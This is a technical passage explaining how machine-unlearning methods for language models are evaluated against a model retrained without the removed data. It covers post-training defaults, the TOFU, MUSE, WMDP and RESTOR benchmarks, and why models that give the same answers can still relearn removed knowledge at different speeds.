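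A developer can choose the default by choosing the penalties. In the same experiments, some models predicted the reward for each possible answer, which was +1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always giving the same label gets an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. This is worse than the 0 for declining, so a model that falls back on its default will decline.

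### How post-training sets the default

Language models also have a default, but it seems to come from a different part of their training. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, meaning they trained the existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Some examples were questions about facts the model had already learned, and others were about facts it had not.

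When the model cannot connect a question to anything it learned in pretraining, it can still reduce its error by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess":

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i).$$

$D_{\text{unf}}$ contains only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, $x_i$ is a question, and $s_i$ is its answer or reward. This is the earlier formula with a much smaller set of examples. The hypothesis is that the model gives the same blind guess when it is later given an unfamiliar question.

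They tested this by changing only the unfamiliar examples. In a multiple-choice task, they made B the answer to half of the unfamiliar examples and C the answer to the other half, while the answers to the familiar examples were split equally among all four letters. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C. When the answers to the unfamiliar examples were also split equally among the four letters, the predictions moved towards 25% each.

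With trivia questions, the models' default response to unfamiliar questions was a whole reply. A model fine-tuned only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A model fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" on unfamiliar examples gave that reply more often instead. This did not work when the same number of "I don't know" answers were assigned without regard to familiarity, because the model then gave that reply about as often on familiar questions.

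Rewards had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave a model +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for declining. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average. When the reward for declining was −3, guessing was better, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. It declined to answer them when the reward for declining was 0.

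On Q2, a retrained model that spreads its guesses evenly over five temperatures has a 20% chance of being right, so a guess scores 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−3) = −2 points on average. It should answer if declining loses 3 points and decline if declining loses none. The retain set supports the same estimate in both cases, so a model that says "I don't know" to Q2 may still have learned enough to make a good guess.

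These results suggest that a model loses the right answer because the data was removed, and that post-training largely determines what it says instead. The evidence is incomplete, because Kang and colleagues used questions their model happened not to know, without removing anything from its pretraining data. Rathi and Radford did remove a subject, but from much smaller models. The two findings probably combine, since a removed topic is unfamiliar by design, but the remaining data can still shift the model's answer towards something similar, as with dogs and cats.

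Removing pretraining data can also change what a model learns from post-training, even if the post-training data stay the same. Suppose those data contain 50 questions about tarn blight with correct answers. The original model already knows these facts, so the examples do little to change its default. The same examples are unfamiliar to a model trained without the 1,000 documents, and by Kang and colleagues' account, they would encourage it to state specific names and temperatures that it does not know.

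Kang and colleagues tested what the pretrained model knew to decide which examples should say "I don't know". After removing the tarn blight documents, a developer who wants honest answers could keep the same examples, whose labels give the correct answers about tarn blight. The model would then probably answer Q1 with a made-up name. The developer could instead keep the same procedure and run the test again, which would change those labels to "I don't know". The model would then probably answer Q1 with "I don't know".

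Developers often add safety training as well as filtering. *Safety Pretraining* describes filtering unsafe web pages, rewriting some of them, and adding artificial examples of refusals to the pretraining data. A model trained this way differs from an ordinary one in much more than the missing pages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers filtered out personal data and sexual content, then merged the behaviour of a separate safety model into the final one. If they also removed a hazardous topic from the pretraining data, a refusal from the final model would be weak evidence of what the removal had done.

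## What unlearning evaluations take as the right answer

The same reply can pass one evaluation of unlearning and fail another, because evaluations have different standards for how a model without the data should answer. Suppose an unlearned model replies "I don't know" to Q1. It passes a test that only checks whether the organism's name is missing, but fails one that compares it with retrained models if those models usually make up a Latin name. The language model evaluations TOFU, MUSE, WMDP and RESTOR each set a different target.

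### TOFU: a model fine-tuned without the authors

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned one copy of a pretrained model on all 4,000 pairs and another only on the pairs about authors outside the forget set, which covers 2, 10 or 20 authors. The second copy serves as the retrained model. Because the authors are invented, the pretraining data should contain nothing about them.

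The evaluation starts from a truth ratio, which compares how probable the model finds wrong and right answers to a question $q$:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, the five answers $\hat a$ are wrong but similarly worded, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents keep answers from scoring low just because they are long. For example, one question is which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and romance is one of the wrong ones. If the adjusted probabilities are 0.6 for the right answer and 0.3 on average for the wrong ones, the ratio is 0.5. A model with no preference has a ratio of 1.

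Maini and colleagues then compare the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 70% of the retrained model's ratios are below 1 but only 40% of the unlearned model's are, the gap at 1 is 30 percentage points. The p-value is the chance that the largest gap would be at least as big as the one observed if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU calls this p-value "forget quality", and a value below 0.05 means the test distinguishes the two models.

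A pass means less when the forget set is small. With two authors and 40 questions, the gap has to reach about 30 points before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, about 10 points is enough. Even so, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a p-value of 0.05 on the two-author version. Some did on larger forget sets, but those models had become unusable.

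Not all later papers keep this target. *TULIP* (2026) still compares models with one trained only on the retain set, but *KUDA* (2026) counts unlearning as successful when the truth ratio is close to 1. The retrained model's ratios need not be 1, since some right answers sound more likely than the alternatives and others less likely. Suppose half of its ratios are below 1 and half above. A model with a ratio of exactly 1 on all 40 questions would meet *KUDA*'s target, but the gap would be 50 points and its forget quality only about 0.0001.

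Even with a retrained model for comparison, the score depends on which answers the test uses. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that gradient ascent on the two-author version raised the base-10 logarithm of forget quality from −20.73 to −5.03. The model still failed, with a p-value of about 0.00001, but the score had improved a lot even though the model still gave the original answers word for word in the paper's printed examples. The score became far worse when the test used the original answers instead of paraphrases.

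Cho and colleagues prefer to sample replies from both models and measure how probable each model finds the other's replies. This also shows what a retrained model says when it lacks a fact. They asked for the profession of the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, another invented author. Three retrained models that differed only in their random seed gave these probabilities:

| Reply | Seed A | Seed B | Seed C |
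|---|---|---|---|
| A professional videographer | 30% | 6% | 0.2% |
| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 15% | 41% | 18% |
| A professional photographer | 2.5% | 1.4% | 3.0% |

Cho and colleagues stress how similar the three models are. That is fair for the dermatologist reply, but the videographer reply goes from being the most likely to having a probability of about one in 600. All three models guess a plausible profession, which the unlearned models mostly do not. Each of the five unlearning methods tested gave every reply in the table a probability below one in a million. The unlearned models repeated single words, wrote gibberish, refused, or said "civil engineer". No method came as close to a retrained model as the retrained models came to one another.

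### MUSE: two standards in one benchmark

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists six things people want from unlearning. The model should not recite the removed text, answer questions about it or reveal that the text was in its training data. It should also keep its other knowledge, and the method should handle large forget sets and repeated removal requests.

The first two scores use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. For example, the correct answer to a question about a British MP's new position is "The SNP's new treasurer". A model that never saw the article might guess "The SNP's new spokesman", which is wrong but shares three of the four words, so it scores about 75 out of 100.

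The privacy score uses a membership inference attack. Let AUC be the chance that a randomly chosen removed article looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen article it never trained on. Then

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

On the news articles, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected if removed and unseen articles are equally familiar to the model. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.235 would score −50%, because the removed articles are still more familiar to it than unseen ones. One with an AUC of 0.94 would score +100%, because the removed articles are less familiar to it than articles it was never trained on. An attacker could use either result to infer that the articles were once in the training data. Lee and colleagues accept scores between −5% and 5%.

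Some of their results on BBC news articles were:

| Model | Reciting removed text | Questions on removed text | Privacy leakage | Questions on kept text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on kept text | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6% | 28.3 |

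(The last row is a method named after the books its inventors first used it on.)

Plain gradient ascent leaves the model useless, as the last column shows, but it beats the retrained model in the first two columns because MUSE treats lower scores there as better. It also misses the privacy target by only 0.2 points. If the target in the first two columns were the retrained model's score instead of zero, gradient ascent would miss by 20.8 and 33.1 points.

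MUSE therefore applies two standards to the same removed text: scores for reciting it and answering questions about it should be zero, while privacy leakage should match the retrained model's. Researchers still use both standards. *GROM* (2026) treats less recitation as always better but aims for leakage close to the retrained model's. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the attack behind the leakage score can give quite different results depending on which texts are sampled.

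In the other half of the benchmark, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is pages from a fan wiki. A model trained only on the wiki pages scored 28.9 on questions about the novels. Some of that score is probably due to word overlap, but the wiki also describes the same characters and spells. An unlearned model that scores zero on these questions has therefore lost knowledge it should have kept from the wiki.

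### WMDP: the score from guessing

WMDP, which includes the biology questions used to test the filtered models, has no retrained model for comparison. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote four-option questions about biology, computer security and chemistry. The first version had 4,157 questions, and *TULIP* now gives the total as 3,668, including 1,273 about biology. Unlearning is meant to lower accuracy towards the 25% expected from guessing while keeping general knowledge intact. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) also takes lower accuracy as a sign of stronger unlearning.

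Li and colleagues tested their own method, CUT, which pushes a model's internal activity on hazardous text towards that of a novice. It cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%. To interpret these figures, suppose the model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random:

$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

Then $k$ fell from 54% to about 6%, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But on MMLU the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues had wanted to keep.

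The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, but a retrained model may do neither. O'Brien and colleagues' two filtered models still scored nine or ten points above guessing when they saw all four options, so a method that forced a similar model down to 25% would remove more than leaving the documents out of training did. Retrained models can also do worse than guessing, as Sindlinger and colleagues' largest one did on word order.

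Both can happen within one topic. Suppose Q1 offers *Morvella pallida* and three relatives that the retain set mentions often. The retrained model may nearly always pick a familiar name and so be wrong nearly every time. Suppose Q2 offers 5, 18, 31 and 45 °C. The model will probably pick 31, correctly, because the related fungi stop growing at about that temperature. On a test with 75 questions like Q1 and 25 like Q2, the retrained model could score 25%. Random guessing would give the same total, but with quite different answers.

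None of this is a defect if the aim is only to make a model less capable. Yoon and colleagues say that WMDP measures this loss of capability, not equivalence to retraining. A score near 25% therefore shows that the model does badly on the questions, but it doesn't show how a model trained without the topic would have done.

### RESTOR: answers that should come back

A model that has lost the right answer has succeeded on WMDP but may have failed on RESTOR. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025) study training data that overwrites something the model already knew. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 real people and other subjects, of which Llama-3 8B could answer 65%. They trained it further on 3,000 passages containing false versions of the facts, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, with each false fact appearing 60 times. They then tested whether unlearning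 methods could undo the effect of those passages without being given the correct facts.

The right answer here is the one the model gave before it trained on the false passages. A separate language model grades three replies to each question, and the model is counted as correct if most of its replies are. Suppose a model had learned that tarn blight stops growing at 31 °C and then trained on faulty pages that say 45 °C. If it answers 31 °C after unlearning, it has recovered the fact. If it answers 20 °C, it has forgotten the false value without recovering the true one, and if it still answers 45 °C, unlearning has not changed its answer. "I don't know" would also be incorrect, since a model that never trained on the faulty pages would have answered 31 °C.

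Gradient ascent removed the false answers but did not restore the true ones, and it sometimes damaged the model's remaining knowledge of the same subjects. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a related method that limits how far the model moves from the original, recovered the true answers in most cases. Recovery was more likely when the original model had high confidence in the fact. Rezaei and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks had found such methods comparable because those benchmarks mainly tested forgetting and general usefulness.

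### Putting the retrained model through the tests

If the retrained model is the standard, it should pass any test of unlearning. Yang and Yeung checked this in the experiments behind their theorem. They used nine open models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and ran each with five random seeds, giving 45 combinations of model and seed, or "cells". In each cell they taught the model four invented facts to forget and four to keep, then made 16 or 20 unlearned candidates with different methods and settings, 820 in total. They also repeated the training without the facts to be forgotten, which gave each cell a matched retrained model.

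A common way to grade candidates is to compare them with the retrained model on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung took the candidates that this criterion rated adequate and tested them on new phrasings of the same facts. Their loss was on average 2.82 nats below the level for facts that the model had never learned. Each nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability, so they gave the correct answers about 17 times the probability they would have had without any learning. The 95% interval, 2.48 to 3.16 nats, corresponds to a factor of 12 to 24. A candidate can thus match the retrained model on the sentences an evaluator happens to use and still remember the facts. (The never-learned level is a fair target here because these facts, unlike TOFU's, are arbitrary.)

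Yang and Yeung had also designed a certificate with fixed limits. To pass, a candidate had to show no significant sign of remembering the removed facts, have a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the facts to keep, and end up within 0.5 nats of the original model after relearning the removed ones. Only three of the 820 candidates passed, but the matched retrained model also passed in only one of the 45 cells, so the low pass rate doesn't by itself show that the unlearning methods failed. The retrained model met the condition on remembering in 43 cells, the one on kept facts in 11 and the one on relearning in 7.

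The limits were too strict. A loss of 0.5 nats means giving the right answer a probability of about 61%. The original model had trained on the facts to keep and had not gone through unlearning, yet its median loss on them was 1.2 nats, a probability of about 30%. It met the 0.5-nat limit in only four cells. An evaluator without a retrained model would have had no direct way to notice that the correct result also fails.

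Retraining results also vary from run to run. In one cell from each family, Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining three times and compared the results fact by fact. For each family, they reported the gap that nine out of ten comparisons stayed within. The median of these five figures is the 0.93 nats mentioned at the start. They ranged from 0.82 nats to 2.92 nats for the Qwen models, and 2.92 nats is a factor of about 19 in probability. A difference of two nats from a single retrained model would therefore be a clear miss in one family but ordinary noise in another.

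They then set new limits relative to the retrained model, with a tolerance for each family based on its own noise. Under these limits, 38 candidates passed, in 15 cells, and 29 of the 38 were Qwen models. When they applied the smallest family's tolerance to every family, only four passed. The more the retrained models differ from one another, the easier it is for a candidate to be as close to one of them as they are to each other. So a pass in a noisy family is less a measure of the method than of how loosely retraining determines the answer.

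These tolerances come from only three repeats, on small models with four forgotten facts each, so larger models could vary more or less. Yang and Yeung also showed that a model can pass tests that check only its outputs even when its knowledge is intact.

### Paraphrases and unintended losses

An evaluation that checks for one particular answer can also miss which other replies became more likely. A model's probabilities for all possible replies add up to 1, so if unlearning cuts the probability of one sentence from 0.9 to 0.1, other replies must gain a total of 0.8. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* that much of this probability goes to replies that were already likely, which are often paraphrases of the sentence the model was supposed to forget.

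In one example from TOFU, a model had learned that the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning with NPO, the length-adjusted probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and its ROUGE-L score fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Judged by these scores, the model had forgotten most of the answer, but its new reply, "She mainly writes in English," still contained the fact. Gradient ascent got even better forgetting scores. When asked about another author's parents, the model repeated the word "always" and scored 0.00 on every measure.

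The first example is inconclusive because English is an easy guess. A model trained without data on Hsiao Yun-Hwa might well give the same reply, which would make it the correct answer for the unlearned model too. The repeated "always" is a clearer failure, because the retrained models in Cho and colleagues' experiment answered a similar question with plausible professions. Without a retrained model, an evaluator cannot tell whether "English" is a guess or something the model retained from its original training.

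Evaluations can also miss knowledge that unlearning removes by accident. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning methods that had done well on standard tests of general knowledge. They looked for harmless questions that the original model answered well and the unlearned model did not. They had a language model write questions around keywords from the forget set, and excluded any that the forget set could answer. For example, if a removed text described mixing something dangerous, a question might be about mixing ingredients for cooking. An AI judge gave the lowest mark to 75.2% of the unlearned models' answers to these questions, usually because the answers were incomplete or gibberish.

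Ko and colleagues also trained a model to search for failures on less related subjects, and 98.7% of the questions it found got the lowest mark. Because they rewarded the model for finding questions that unlearned models failed, this figure shows that such questions exist, not that unlearned models fail on nearly all ordinary questions. When they taught the unlearned models the lost answers again, new gaps appeared elsewhere.

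Each unlearned model was compared with its original rather than with a retrained model, but the difference is probably small for this purpose. A retrained model should answer questions like Q3 about as well as the original, so an unlearned model that produces gibberish has moved away from both.

### Stand-ins for the retrained model

Retraining would settle many of these disputes, but in their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) consider even partial retraining too expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. Researchers therefore use cheaper substitutes, each of which captures only part of how the model would behave if the data had been removed.

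RESTOR uses an earlier checkpoint as its standard, a copy of the model saved before it trained on the unwanted data. The checkpoint has the right training history up to that point, including the same seed and document order, so there is no retraining noise. But it lacks everything the model learned afterwards. This does not matter in RESTOR, because the false passages were the last thing the model trained on. Yang and Yeung mixed the facts to keep into the same stage as the facts to forget. Going back to the earlier checkpoint then raised the loss on the kept facts to 6.6 nats, compared with 2.4 for the retrained model. The probability of a right answer was about 0.1% instead of 9%.

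A checkpoint would be almost useless for tarn blight. With the training documents in random order, the last checkpoint before the first of the 1,000 tarn blight documents would typically have been trained on only about 0.1% of the data.

Matched-stage retraining starts from the checkpoint and repeats one stage of training without the unwanted data. TOFU, MUSE, and Yang and Yeung all repeat a final stage of training. This adds the effect of that stage's other data, which the checkpoint lacks, and takes far less compute than retraining from scratch. The result is a faithful retrained model if the unwanted data appeared only in that stage. To meet this condition, Lee and colleagues chose news articles published after their base model's release and, for the novels, a base model whose pretraining data did not include them.

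Hazardous knowledge is rarely confined to one stage of training. Suppose the 1,000 tarn blight documents are in the pretraining data and another 50 questions about the disease are in the post-training data. Repeating post-training without those questions would show what they contributed, but the model would still have learned from the documents and would still name *Morvella pallida*.

Evaluators can train a smaller model from scratch without the topic and use it as a reference. Rathi and Radford's medical models could serve as references for a larger model trained on the same filtered text. A small model is likely to be a reasonable guide to a large model's answers about arbitrary facts, but it may infer less than the large model would, since GPT-4 made better use of scattered clues than GPT-3.5 did.

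Lizzo and Heck describe a variation by Suriyakumar and colleagues, who train two small models, one with the forget set and one without, and use the difference between their outputs to adjust a large model's output. If the small model trained with the forget set gives the organism's name a log-probability of −1 and the other gives it −9, a large model's log-probability of −0.2 drops by 8 nats to −8.2, before its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The method assumes that the forget set affects small and large models equally. For Q2 it probably does not, because a large model that can work out the temperature from the relatives depends less on the forget set.

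The survey also covers two other substitutes. Sharded training splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions, so that a developer retrains only the models whose parts contained the unwanted data. The resulting system has not been trained on that data, but ordinary language models are not trained this way. Sharding also saves little retraining when a topic is scattered across the parts. If the million documents are spread at random over ten parts, each part contains about 100 of the 1,000 on tarn blight, and the developer has to retrain all ten models. Knowledge gap alignment instead trains the model to treat the forget set much as a model treats unrelated text it has never seen. This imitates ignorance in general, which suits Q1 better than Q2.

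For a topic spread through pretraining, the smaller retrained model seems the most useful of these, because only it removes the documents from the stage where the model learned them without changing the kind of model. Its main weakness is its smaller scale, and a developer can partly measure the effect of scale by training models of several sizes, with a few seeds each. If the share of correct answers to Q2 rises with size, the full-sized retrained model would probably do at least as well as the largest one tested. In that case, an unlearned model that does clearly worse than the largest one tested has probably lost more than the 1,000 documents taught it.

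## Giving the same answers and lacking the same knowledge

Most of these evaluations test only a model's answers. Even if an unlearned model answers every test question exactly as the retrained model does, the 1,000 documents may still have left something in its weights that a little further training would bring out. Whether that matters depends on what we mean by "the model that never saw the documents".

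### Equal answers and equal learning

Two models are behaviourally equivalent on a set of queries $Q$ if they give every possible reply with the same probability:

$$f_{\theta_1}(q) = f_{\theta_2}(q) \quad \text{for every } q \in Q.$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the models' weights, and $f_\theta(q)$ gives the probability of every possible reply to $q$. An evaluator can check this for a finite set of questions, such as TOFU's 40 questions about two authors. In 2015, Cao and Yang asked for equivalence on all queries, a much stronger condition that nobody can establish by asking questions one at a time. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) proves that even when an unlearning guarantee holds, slightly altered inputs designed for a particular model can make unlearned and retrained models easier to tell apart.

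Relearning equivalence compares the models after both have had the same further training $u$:

$$f_{u(\theta_1)}(q) = f_{u(\theta_2)}(q).$$

Neel and colleagues' definition of unlearning covers how quickly a model would learn a fact, because one of its sets $S$ could contain all the models that would learn the name *Morvella pallida* within 100 training steps. Evaluators who compare only answers therefore leave out part of the original definition.

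Two models can give the same answer to every query and still relearn at different speeds. Suppose two tiny models each multiply their input by two weights. One has weights 2 and 3, the other 1 and 6, so both answer $6x$ to every $x$. Each is then trained for one step on an example where the right answer to $x = 1$ is 7, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01. The first model's weights become 2.03 and 3.02, which raises its answer to about 6.13. The second's become 1.06 and 6.01, which raises its answer to about 6.37. The second model's answer moves almost three times as far toward 7, a difference that no query before training could have revealed.

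A language model's weights can also change without changing its outputs. Part of a transformer multiplies two tables of weights, called queries and keys. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that scaling one table up and the other down by the same factor leaves every output unchanged but changes the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) concludes more generally that models with equal losses can learn differently.

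Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove a related result for a finite set of queries. They treat a network as a list of features $\phi(x)$, computed from the input, followed by a last layer that turns features into predictions. If training adjusts only the last layer, one step on example $i$ changes the prediction on example $j$ by

$$-\eta\,\big(\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)\big)\,g_i,$$

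where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction on example $i$. Two models that agree now will stay agreed after every such step only if the products $\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)$ match. Suppose the product for two questions about tarn blight is 0.9 in the unlearned model and 0.1 in the retrained one. Training on the first question then moves the unlearned model's prediction on the second nine times as far.

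### Teaching some removed facts and testing others

How quickly a model relearns something can reveal knowledge that its answers don't show. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes a speech model that learned German and then lost it while learning another language. It relearned German faster than control models, which researchers call the savings effect. Most of the advantage depended on the network's earliest layers.

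If an evaluator trains the unlearned model on a removed fact, such as the organism's name, and the model then gives that fact, it may have learned it again. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by splitting the removed facts into two groups, $T$ and $V$, that are as independent as possible. They trained the unlearned model on $T$ and tested it on $V$. Training on $T$ encourages the model to answer again but should not help it guess $V$, so any answers to $V$ that come back must have been in the weights.

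They define removal precisely. Let $Y$ be the true answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The information is gone if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If history had gone the other way, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. This suits arbitrary facts such as the answer to Q1. For Q2 the condition is too strict, because even the retrained model's weights depend on the relatives' temperatures and so carry information about the answer.

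Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B on four datasets:

- Years contains the dates of major events of the 20th century.
- For MMLU, they grouped the subjects into ten categories, so that no category appeared in both $T$ and $V$.
- WMDP-Deduped has 785 questions from WMDP, left after they removed near-duplicates and questions that test skills.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented people with random years of birth, which they first had to teach the model.

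In each case, $T$ had 628 questions and $V$ had 157. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on text whose content the model should keep, and training on wrong answers.

Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after training on $T$, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For the three datasets of facts learned in pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. The ratio doesn't correct for guessing, so it slightly overstates recovery. If the original model scored 70%, a rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored 61.6% and had regained 81% of the original model's lead over guessing.

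The results for the birthdays were different. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for the other two methods stayed below 35%. Since guessing gives at least 25%, those two methods had removed most of the model's knowledge of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger also took a model that had not been trained on any of the birthdays and trained it on $T$. Its best score on $V$ was 31.2%, so training on $T$ taught it little about $V$.

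An earlier version of the paper reported that these birthdays did come back. A reviewer's question led the researchers to discover that some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and fixing this reversed the result. The test therefore depends heavily on how carefully researchers build the dataset.

They also checked that the test can find information they knew was still in the model. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, but training on some of the removed birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not uncover the rest.

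A reader of Roger's post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* objected that the test may be too harsh, because removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a hole of the same shape that a little new text would quickly fill. Roger replied that if the facts are so easy to recover, removing them this way offers little protection against someone who wants them. The reply is stronger for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because training on some birthdays cannot restore other, unrelated ones unless the model still contains information about them, which would mean the unlearning method had not removed them.

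Later work supports the contrast between the birthdays and the other facts. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that, in models that handle both images and text, knowledge from fine-tuning collapses much faster under unlearning than knowledge from pretraining. Benchmarks that rely on fine-tuning, such as TOFU, may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it would be on a hazardous topic that the model learned about in pretraining.

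### Two students with the same teacher

Deeb and Roger's unlearned models did not closely match a retrained model's answers, so their result leaves open whether a closer match would solve the problem. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a model directly on the answers of another model that had never learned the material.

In one experiment, researchers trained a reference model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained an "oracle" of the same design on only the English, to represent the retrained model. They then trained two student models to reproduce the oracle's probabilities for both English and Korean text. One student began as a copy of the reference model, which knew Korean, and the other began with random weights. A second experiment used models with 300 million parameters.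 The skills to keep were addition and subtraction, and the skills to remove were multiplication and division.

Both students came to match the oracle almost perfectly. Their loss, the KL divergence between their predictions and the oracle's, fell towards zero. The researchers then trained all three models on the removed material for 500 steps, at ten different learning rates. The student that started as the reference model learned it much faster than the oracle in both experiments, while the one that started with random weights learned it at about the oracle's speed.

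The students had the same teacher and gave nearly the same answers, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The copied student had learned to answer like a model without Korean, but Korean was still easy to recover from its weights. This is strong evidence against defining the counterfactual by answers alone, because both students answered as the oracle would but only one also learned as the oracle would.

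Small differences between the students' answers and the oracle's might explain part of the gap, since the loss was near zero but not exactly zero, and the students matched the oracle only on the kinds of text they trained on. But the example with weights 2 and 3 shows that the gap could remain even if the answers matched perfectly.

The random student is a difficult case for definitions based on data. It passed both tests, but it trained on Korean text, with the oracle's predictions in place of the real next words, so strictly it isn't a model trained without the forget set. It seems an acceptable substitute for the retrained model if a developer cares about what a model knows and can quickly learn, but not if a person wants their records to play no part in training.

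Lee and colleagues found that a randomly initialized student also relearned more slowly when its teacher was an ordinary unlearned model instead of an oracle, sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A version that needs less computation mixes random noise into the unlearned model's weights, then repairs the damage by training on the answers the model gave before the noise was added. At its strongest setting, this version resisted relearning as well as the filtered model, with 60–80% of the computing power. On WMDP, with a model of about 2 billion parameters, it also slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88%.

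### How quickly a model learns what it never knew

More recent comparisons support the result for models that reach the same score in different ways. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) studied how chess models learn to respond when their king is in check. Some models were never trained to predict replies to check, though they still saw those replies in the games they read. Others learned the skill and then lost it, either through unlearning or because the researchers stopped training them on it. When the researchers restored the missing training, the models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as those that had lost it, even when both started with the same probability of making a legal move.

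Models that had unlearned how to reply to check through gradient ascent regained most of the skill within 12 steps of ordinary chess training that still left out replies to check, while models that had never learned it hardly changed. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers an explanation from a small network whose workings researchers can read, in which training on unrelated material moved the weights almost straight back along the path they had taken during erasure.

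The advantage was smaller where removal had been less thorough. For subject–verb agreement in web text, neither gradient ascent nor stopping the training reduced the skill to the level of a model that never learned it. Models that had never trained on it needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens as the others.

Leaving a skill out of training gives limited protection against a model learning it later, because the model can use everything else it knows. Late in training, the chess models needed less than 1% of the tokens that a new model would need to learn to respond to check, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting 50 preparatory steps without the missing training. An equally difficult but arbitrary rule, made by shuffling the move labels, took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn as the real one. The models could partly infer the real skill from the rest of chess, like the answer to Q2, and they needed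 fewer tokens to learn it as they improved. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted further training on 300 million tokens, but Marosi and Antal note that this was 0.055% of the amount used in pretraining.

Unlearning can also leave a model worse at learning a new task than a model retrained without the data. Dolgova and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove the influence of 20% of a small image classifier's training images, and compared the results with retraining. They then froze each model's features and trained a new last layer to recognize flowers. The retrained model reached 90.3% accuracy and the original 89.7%, but one model that had unlearned by training on random labels reached 75.5%. Models whose features differed more from the retrained model's usually did worse. When the researchers restored missing features in one unlearned model, it regained most of the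 lost accuracy, so the missing features were at least partly responsible.

They also prove that removing data can require a model to learn something new. In their example, a model trained on the full data learns a simple shortcut because a small group of examples cancels out a subtler pattern. Without that group, the subtler pattern becomes useful, and a retrained model learns it. An unlearning method that only removes what the original model learned could therefore never produce the retrained model.

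### When the test teaches the answer

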